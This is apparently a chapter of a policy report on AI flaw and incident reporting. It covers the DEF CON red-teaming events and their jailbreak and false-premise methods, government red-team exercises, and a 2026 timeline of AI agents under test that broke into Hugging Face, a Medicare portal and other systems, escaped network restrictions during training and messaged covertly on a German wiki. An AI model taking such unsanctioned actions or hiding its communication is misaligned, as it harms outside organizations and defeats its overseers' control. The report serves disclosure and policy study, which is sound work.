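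An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, and a chatbot may obey it when it reads the page. ATLAS covers such attacks, but a CVE number fits them less well. Many models may share the weakness, the attack may work only some of the time, and the maker may be unable to fix the weakness with a single update.

The wrong dose fits neither system, because nobody attacked the chatbot. The "affected versions" would also be hard to fill in. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) explains that AI failures depend closely on context, can arise whenever a company updates data or retrains a model, and are hard to trace to a cause from visible behavior. The chatbot might give the right dose if the father worded his question differently.

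AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, can cause harm without anyone breaking in. For example, an agent with permission to manage a company's files might delete the wrong ones while using only the access it was given. Anthropic and Microsoft both told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that federal guidance on security incidents does not fit cases in which an authorized agent causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Other respondents wanted a database like CVE for AI vulnerabilities. In *AI Incident Management*, NIST proposes to update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

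### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A group of technology companies wants to go further than MITRE's exchange. On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published the group's draft for public comment. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) that would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organizations, and look for safeguards that fail repeatedly. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules. The foundation cites NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation as an example.

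The drafters include Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before. The drafters belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members by then, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

SAFE's reviews would examine the whole system around a failure, including the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring and the people in charge. That would help with investigation, where most AI incident databases are weak. Cybersecurity Dive reported that members would also face deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. But the drafters emphasized learning over enforcement, and it is unclear what would happen to a member that missed a deadline or withheld its logs.

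The foundation does not name Anthropic, Google or OpenAI among the drafters, though they could still join. But all three joined Akrites, an effort the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced in June to fix and disclose flaws in open-source software. As with CVE, companies seem to find it easier to cooperate on flaws in shared software than to report their own incidents.

SAFE has no record to judge yet. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, published when the alliance was just over a month old, described the exchange as still to come. It also reported that Nvidia was handing the alliance over to the foundation so that no single vendor would steer it.

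### A voluntary program at NIST

H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would instead give the job to NIST, a government body that develops standards and does not regulate AI companies. The House Science Committee approved the bill in June 2026. Representative Deborah Ross proposed a revised text that month, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). It would have NIST work out common definitions with companies, researchers and civil-society groups, and create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. NIST could run the database itself or leave that to a university or research institution.

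The text defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition requires neither malicious intent nor actual harm, so the dosing error would qualify even if it had not yet hurt a child. This makes the definition much broader than CVE's.

The bill's provisions on incidents are more limited. NIST would only convene people to consider a process for tracking incidents and to assess whether voluntary tracking would be worth the cost. Nobody would have to report incidents, and the bill contains no penalties, funding or protection from lawsuits. The legal risk that McGregor blames for companies' silence would therefore remain. NIST would have up to three years after the bill became law to report to Congress.

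The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills in a larger AI package had reached the House floor. Representative Jay Obernolte said they could be combined for a vote in December, but it is unclear whether H.R. 9333 would be included. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new session begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, as did a similar bill on AI incident reporting that the same committee approved in 2024.

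Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a separate bill to put the federal center for AI standards into law. Lawmakers propose giving the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

H.R. 9333 would create part of an institution. It would require NIST by law to run the program, making the program more durable than CVE, which depends on a contract, or the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the clearinghouse as a voluntary collaboration with industry, and a later president could revoke the order. NIST has its own staff, but without new money it would have to take them from other work. NIST would also have no authority over AI companies.

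This lack of authority matters most when a company holds the information. Researchers and users can find many flaws from outside, and NIST could record those without the company's consent, as CVE does. But the logs that explain an incident usually stay with the company, and NIST could only ask for them. Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that it encourages candor, and that a reporting duty works badly until people agree on what to report. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a rival bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would not wait for such agreement. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents within seven days.

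A voluntary register can also acquire legal force. In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix certain software flaws, identified by CVE number, by set deadlines. A government could use a database of AI flaws similarly, for example by forbidding its agencies to buy a chatbot with a listed flaw that the maker had not fixed. However, CISA's order bound only the agencies, and it covered flaws that already had an agreed name and a known remedy, which many AI failures still lack.

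## Public red-teaming at DEF CON

Volunteers at DEF CON have twice searched in public for the kind of AI flaws a register would record. In 2023 they competed to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave, and in 2024 they wrote reports on how one model fell short of its maker's claims.

### The 2023 challenge

The idea came from Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, a machine learning security group at DEF CON. In 2022 he set up an image generator at the convention and let visitors try to break it. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, it was hard to get companies to take part in a larger event. A few were interested until ChatGPT came out that November and people began posting its failures online. The companies' lawyers and communications staff then expected the same from the hackers, and by the end of January 2023 the organizers had decided to cancel the larger event.

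Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, revived the plan with a trial event for 30 college students in March. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy liked the idea because it matched the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and with its support the companies came back. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence that year, led the design of the challenges. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI as the companies that supplied models. The organizers agreed to keep the models anonymous and to wait six months before disclosing the findings.

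Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make an arithmetic mistake. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. According to the organizers' initial figures in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days and exchanged about 164,000 messages with the models. They submitted 6,384 conversations, and graders accepted 2,702.

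### What the contestants found

The organizers published their transparency report on April 3, 2024, almost eight months after the event. The table combines their conversation counts with the report's success rates, as given in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

| What contestants tried to make the model do | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
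| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Assert that an invented place exists | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a credit card number or grant administrator rights | 3,728 | More than half |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat groups inconsistently by overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

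Contestants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had won, so the 76% means that graders agreed with them about three times in four, not that the chatbots got three-quarters of their sums wrong. Across all conversations, including those not submitted, the success rate was 15.5%, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). Because contestants were trying to cause failures, even that figure does not measure how often ordinary users encountered them.

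Telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Contestants did better when they built a false assumption into a question. One chatbot accepted that Qatar leads the world in iron production and described the country's rich reserves. Requests for stories and role-play also worked fairly often, and these are hard to block because people often make them for innocent reasons. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what their users already believe. In the invented health chatbot example, the father likewise assumed that his medicine came in only one strength, and the chatbot never questioned it.

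There is little evidence that the event made any model safer. KQED reported at the time that the companies said they would use the data to improve safety, but none appears to have published an account of a change it made as a result. Outsiders cannot check either, because the data did not identify which company's model produced which answer, according to the report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards, so an average over all eight does not describe any actual product.

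The organizers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, according to Crouse's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023). *STAR* (2024), which presents a more systematic method of red-teaming, later compared its own conversations with those from DEF CON. The security expert Bruce Schneier had expected no quick fixes, telling Fortune (2023) that the contestants were more likely to come away with "new, hard problems".

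### From tricks to flaw reports

The second event, in August 2024, was smaller and more demanding. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 people tested one model, OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to stop OLMo from answering harmful requests. The participants' job was to write flaw reports, which document how a system departs from what its maker says it does.

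This required a clear statement of what OLMo should do, so the organizers wrote new documentation for it, called a model card, and deliberately included claims too ambitious for the model to meet. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes then judged whether each reported problem mattered, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the model card.

One bad answer was usually not enough, because language models respond somewhat randomly and nobody claims that they never fail. For example, according to its model card, OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. Suppose a tester asks 20 such questions and the model answers three. That is a 15% failure rate, but a model that refuses exactly 95% of the time would do at least this badly in about 8% of such tests. If the model answers 30 questions out of 200, the failure rate is the same, but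 chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

Participants submitted 200 reports, and the panel sent most of them back at the first stage of review. Many gave another example of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for a clever single example and $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying the smaller bounty for them. The change frustrated one security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks, but after several talks with the panel he learned to demonstrate broader failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the event paid out.

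### One submission from discovery to verdict

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown's CSET, won the prize for the best single submission and described the experience in a blog post for CSET. He began with a jailbreak, switching between languages to get OLMo to give dangerous information it should have withheld. After the adjudicators suggested improvements to his report, he added some statistics and received his first bounty.

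The next day Shea-Blymyer learned of the higher tier but did not understand what it required. An organizer explained the difference between a flaw and a vulnerability and pointed him to some reading. Shea-Blymyer realized he should be attacking the model card. He noticed that it did not cover whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice, and remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research.

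He first tried to get OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law. This worked, but he had to read every answer closely to see whether it was wrong. He then asked about laws that did not exist, which made the answers much easier to judge because any summary of such a law must be made up. Eight prompts produced false information with high probability, and he submitted a report describing them and the success rate of each.

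The adjudicators replied that he was close to a larger bounty but needed 20 different prompts. He wrote 12 more and resubmitted. The panel accepted the report, and the organizers added a warning to the model card that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and that this advice could not replace a qualified person's.

McGregor and colleagues, who evidently describe the same submission, believe this change makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat two incidents in which lawyers filed invented cases. That seems optimistic, because a warning only helps people who read it, and staff at Sullivan & Cromwell later filed false citations even though their firm had a policy on checking them. The model was also as likely to invent laws after the verdict as before, although the Allen Institute could use the report to improve the next version. Other documentation, which the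 participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. The submission's main achievement was to show that an outsider could prove a systematic flaw in two days and get an official response.

Shea-Blymyer raised a harder problem with the method, asking whether a maker should have to change the model card if its model refuses 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people. Someone who looks at enough small groups will find one for which the model does worse than promised. People have to decide whether such a gap matters, even when statistics show that it is real.

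### The organizers' criticism

After two events, the organizers were among the sharpest critics of AI red-teaming. In early 2025, DEF CON and the University of Chicago published the *DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, with a chapter on it titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". According to Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025), the *Almanack* warned that AI vulnerabilities would remain a serious risk without a fundamental overhaul of security practices.

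Cattell's main complaint is that nobody can properly test a model without knowing what it is for. Model cards were supposed to explain this, but he finds most of them fragmentary, with test results that often don't cover large parts of what people will use the model for. He would define a model's uses and restrictions before looking for failures.

He also argues that companies have changed the meaning of red-teaming. In ordinary software security, it is a search for unknown problems. AI companies often use the term for running a set of evaluations, which can only detect problems somebody has already thought of. Even the largest company can't anticipate everything people will ask a general-purpose model. A weekend event adds more people's ideas, but people also invent new attacks after it ends. AI Village's 2025 announcement, *Generative Red Team 3*, gives the example of attackers who hid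 instructions in images.

Cattell therefore wants a standing disclosure system, adapted from the one that produces CVE numbers for software flaws, through which anyone could report a problem at any time. Reports could also challenge a company's evaluations, since these can be flawed too. The goal would be to make each successful attack require substantial resources and work only briefly, though he doesn't expect models to become unbreakable. He points to medical devices, where by his account the law is vague about what makers must do before release but sets detailed requirements for their disclosure programs.

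The weakness of this approach is that a company can resolve a flaw report by promising less. The maker of the health chatbot could add a line to its documentation telling parents not to rely on it for medicine doses, and still let it answer questions about them. McGregor and colleagues call this denylisting, because the maker permits everything except the uses that turn out to be unsafe. The alternative is to list the uses for which the maker has evidence of safety and treat all others as unsupported. That would give testers a clearer target, but companies that sell general-purpose models have a commercial reason to resist it. McGregor and colleagues expect the best solution to combine the two.

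### What outsiders contribute

The events seem more useful as education than as quality control. Cattell started them partly because few people understood both machine learning and security, and similar events had helped the medical device industry build a similar community of experts. The top earner in 2024 had never heard of model evaluations before arriving. SeedAI brought 220 students from 18 states to the 2023 event, and most of them would have had no other chance to test unreleased or commercial models alongside professionals.

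Chowdhury defends public events on the grounds that they bring in a wider range of people than a typical professional red team. This can affect the results. At a rehearsal at Howard University, Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. If the event's organizer could not recognize certain failures, a small team inside a company may well overlook them too.

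*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, accepts that such events teach people to live with AI and watch for its failures. But it objects that companies invite the public only to test systems they have already built, after making the most important decisions. It also argues that red-teaming should examine the organization that builds a model and the society that uses it, as military and security red teams often do. In the chatbot example, prompting would not reveal that the company had no pharmacist on its staff.

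Another limitation is that public events mostly test what people can do by typing into a model. CSET (2024) found that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for this kind of testing, whereas a traditional red team would also try to break into the software around the model. Both kinds of testing are necessary.

### Exercises with governments

Humane Intelligence later ran several exercises with public bodies. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a pilot with NIST in September and October 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tested three language models in everyday roles. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film guide to reveal spoilers. These tasks were less dramatic than many at DEF CON, but closer to the mistakes a health chatbot would make when advising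 an ordinary parent.

Some of the highest scorers then attended a security conference in Virginia that October, where they tested office software and other products from four companies. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but the government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. Government backing had helped persuade companies to join the 2023 event, but in this case it may have let officials withhold the findings. Other companies with the same weaknesses could not learn from them.

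Singapore was more open about its red-teaming exercise. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wanted to test for problems that existing evaluations, designed mainly around Western concerns, might miss. In November and December 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* names the models, which included Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. The exercise also produced data for new benchmarks that could be used after the event.

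IMDA held a second challenge in January 2026, in which more than 80 experts from 14 countries had three hours to extract secret text from seven simulated AI applications, each with an English and a regional-language version. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) concludes that protections were weaker in regional languages. The difference was largest for attacks that disguised or encoded the text, which succeeded in 53% of attempts in regional languages and 22% in English. Attacks that exploited gaps in a system's understanding of a language succeeded 59% of the time in regional languages and 48% in English. But attempts to override the application's instructions did about equally well in both, and appeals to authority or social norms worked better in English (38%) than in regional languages (26%). The experts also worked on the same seven applications in both languages, so practice on one version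 may have helped with the other. The results suggest that testing only in English is not enough, but they do not show that every safeguard works worse in other languages.

A larger competition, run by the private company Gray Swan, tested newer models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute helped analyze the data. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. Some models were much more resistant than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, which is a good reason for companies to share them.

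### One report, many recipients

Outside such events, a person who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues proposed in June 2026, is meant to solve this. Users first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Those who answer yes to the last question get guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Everyone else sees only the questions relevant to their case. Six fields are required, and users can fill in up to 30.

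The tool then produces a standardized, machine-readable report. The user can download it or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI does not keep a copy. If the report names a particular model, the tool suggests who else should receive it. So a pharmacist who discovered the dosing error could notify the chatbot company, the developer of the underlying model and the AI Incident Database all at once.

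She might still not reach the dozen other products built on the same model. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread between companies' systems through such dependencies. They consulted 49 experts, had researchers try early versions of the tool on real flaws, and got several organizations to commit to receiving reports, but they have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The tool also can't ensure that recipients read the reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, and a better form will not change any reasons they have for not doing so.

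### What a permanent program would need

DEF CON's organizers could give participants access that outside testers normally lack. In 2023 they needed special accounts that the companies would not suspend when people repeatedly asked about forbidden subjects. Someone who does this at home may lose her account. Testers also need to know what they are testing. While processing the 2024 reports, the panel discovered that it had connected WildGuard to OLMo more loosely than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, so some of the flaws people found came partly from the setup. A permanent program would have to describe the whole system, including its safeguards, and would ideally let outsiders test it before release.

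Testers also need a safe harbor. McGregor and colleagues want this protection even where a company has no reporting program, and note that security researchers took decades to build a working relationship with the companies whose products they break. A company can promise not to sue testers or close their accounts, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, so full protection would need a change in the law. Companies can reasonably object that a criminal could pose as a researcher, so a safe harbor could require testers to report promptly, avoid other people's data and stop once they have proved the flaw.

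Someone must then assess the reports, and in 2024 the panel struggled with 200 in two days, even though nearly all came from hackers with similar interests. If a chatbot has 100 million users, one in 10,000 of them files a report each year, and each report takes two hours to assess, the work would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 11 full-time staff. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but a small developer could not. Some reports would also need a doctor or lawyer to assess them. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company unable to assess reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training its model to refuse. Ranking testers by their past reports, as commercial bug bounty platforms already do, could reduce the load, but reports from first-time reporters such as the child's father would be assessed last.

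The last requirement is a duty to respond to reports. At DEF CON the adjudicators sat in the same room as the participants, who could walk over and argue with them. Much of the event's success came from those conversations. Elsewhere a company can ignore a report, and a voluntary program gives the sender no remedy except publicity, which may also help attackers. A modest duty could require companies to acknowledge a report within a few days, accept or reject it with reasons by a deadline, and tell other affected companies. It should also stop a company from closing a case by adding only a disclaimer while its product still does what the disclaimer warns against.

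## How the AI agent breaches of 2026 came to light

During 2026, AI agents under test at several organizations reached outside systems and broke into some of them. Outside testers can report only the failures they can see, and the organizations running the tests held most of the records, so those organizations largely decided who would hear about the breaches and when.

The table lists the disclosures in order. "Discovery" is when the organization realized what its agents had done, except in the first row, where Hugging Face discovered an attack on itself.

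| Made public | By whom | What | Event to discovery | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems on July 11–13 | 5 days at most | 4 days at most |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its models were responsible | 9 days | 1 day |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organizations, the first in April | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 6 days |
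| August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs on July 25–28 | 3 days at most | 7 days |
| By September 7 | Reuters, then OpenAI | OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki for about two months | Unknown | Unknown |
| September 24 | Australian government | An OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal on June 19 | 54 days at most | 43 days or more |
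| September 26 | Axios | OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents | Unknown | Unknown |
| Late September | OpenAI | It had paused training after losing control of a run on September 20 | 15 minutes | Days |

### The victim went first

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within a week of the break-in. The company had detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was behind it. The OECD's incident monitor had no further information, and its entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), describes the attacker only as an autonomous AI agent.

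On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's research network led its staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service, which included Hugging Face credentials. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the two companies compared findings on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

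The discovery depended partly on luck. The July 19 alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, which the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have continued to believe it was a possible victim. Hugging Face had the server name and might eventually have made the connection, but a victim with weaker monitoring would not have had that clue.

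OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which on-call staff traced to a test, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline but resumed testing two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July alert did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. It adds that monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on these tests, and that the company's current versions would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

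Nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the missed warnings if the company had not published them. In its first statement, OpenAI gave no dates and said only that its security team had discovered the activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* then reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI had noticed the activity only well after Hugging Face contained the threat. OpenAI's August timeline supports this.

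The full account took 36 days to appear. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, while AI executives were demanding more detail. Hugging Face published a 23-page report a few days later, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its July statement. A month's wait for a complex investigation seems reasonable, especially since the preliminary statement came quickly.

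OpenAI was much faster to report an ordinary software flaw. On July 6, a day after it began investigating the system failure, it told the software company JFrog about a weakness that the agents had exploited in one of JFrog's products. Security teams have long-established rules for this kind of disclosure, but OpenAI's staff had no comparable practice to follow in deciding whom to inform about agents that were escaping their restrictions.

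### One admission leads to another

In response to OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began a review on July 23 of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The company praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

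Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out if OpenAI had kept quiet, which is the best evidence in the episode for voluntary disclosure.

The episode also illustrates the limits of voluntary disclosure. Records of the earliest incident had existed since April, but Anthropic did not discover it until a rival's embarrassment prompted it to look. Anthropic calls its review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained. It attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, which left internet access open without either company realizing. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment.

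Anthropic did not name the three organizations. This protects them, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what happened. Hugging Face could publish its own findings, and readers could compare them with OpenAI's.

Meta also disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into an outside organization's systems during a security test. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration similar to those at other companies.

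### A public institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests other organizations' models for dangerous abilities, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

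The institute noticed the activity on July 28, stopped the tests within about an hour and published its account a week later. Before publishing, it informed GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to notify the affected users. It found no evidence of resulting harm, partly because a volunteer maintainer of one targeted project had rejected malicious code from an agent.

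This was the quickest discovery of the summer, but it came from general security monitoring, because the institute had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It says it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Public ownership therefore did not prevent the kind of mistake companies were making. It may have made disclosure easier, since the institute had no product to sell and most of the bad behavior came from other organizations' models.

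Anthropic knew by July 24 that Mythos 5 had attacked a real company but did not say so publicly until July 30. The institute's trouble with the same model began on July 25, and neither organization's announcement mentions a private warning before July 30. A warning might have changed nothing, because OpenAI's statement was already public and the institute had kept testing. Still, what Anthropic had learned was relevant to anyone running security tests on Mythos 5 that week.

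### The German wiki

In the next case, OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages for about two months on DseWiki, a mostly dormant German site about programming. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not rebut the allegation about executives.

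The company did not say when it learned of the activity, so nobody can calculate the delay, but there are some clues. An independent group called the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and roughly half of the accounts behind them had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after the site had visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred, plausibly but from circumstantial evidence, that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down.

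OpenAI defended its silence by saying that the episode resembled cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behavior. It was right about the lack of a standard. Its first argument is weaker, because the wiki belonged to somebody else and its moderators had been deleting the agents' pages since June. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, it refused to answer. The European Union has a reporting law, and the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but did not say when the report had arrived.

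### Eighty-four days

On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, together with six reports. None of them covered a break-in at Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance program, although OpenAI had emailed the agency about it six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* offers the innocent explanation that the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Even on that track, OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

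Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on September 24. The 84-day delay he cited runs from June 18, the US date of the breach, to September 10 in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents presented to the Australian parliament date the breach to the early hours of June 19 local time. The delay was therefore 83 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, so roughly two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI knew and at least 29 days came after.

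OpenAI attributed the second part to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company reviewing billions of test and training runs needs time to avoid false alarms, but Hugging Face had published a useful notice within days while admitting how much it did not know.

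The extra time did not produce a reliable account either. In the September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its September 29 statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It may have learned more in the meantime. OpenAI said in both that the model did not access individual patients' records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

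The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman in California in early September, before the email, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. An agreed contact point for AI incidents would have prevented most of the government's delay, but it would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI waited before sending the email.

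### Counts that do not add up

In late July OpenAI wrote of "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The two figures cover different categories and do not conflict. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported that the company was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and that the attack on Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found.

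The largest number came from the press. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* adds that these ranged widely in severity, included failed attempts, and mostly caused no real-world harm. Neither company has published a matching total. Because a failed attempt could apparently count the same as a successful breach, the figure is a poor measure of how much damage occurred.

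The more careful counts are also hard to compare. Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, grouping four runs that affected the same organization. The UK institute counted 19 actions, although most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Per run, the institute's rate was about one in 12 and Anthropic's about one in 23,500. This roughly 2,000-fold difference does not measure relative danger, because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic searched a huge collection of runs in which access was merely possible. Without agreed definitions of an incident and of which runs to count, nobody can tell from these disclosures whether the problem is growing or which developer handles it best.

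### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20 an internal OpenAI model got past its network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It had already paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson told Axios that training would resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards and alignment improvements were in place.

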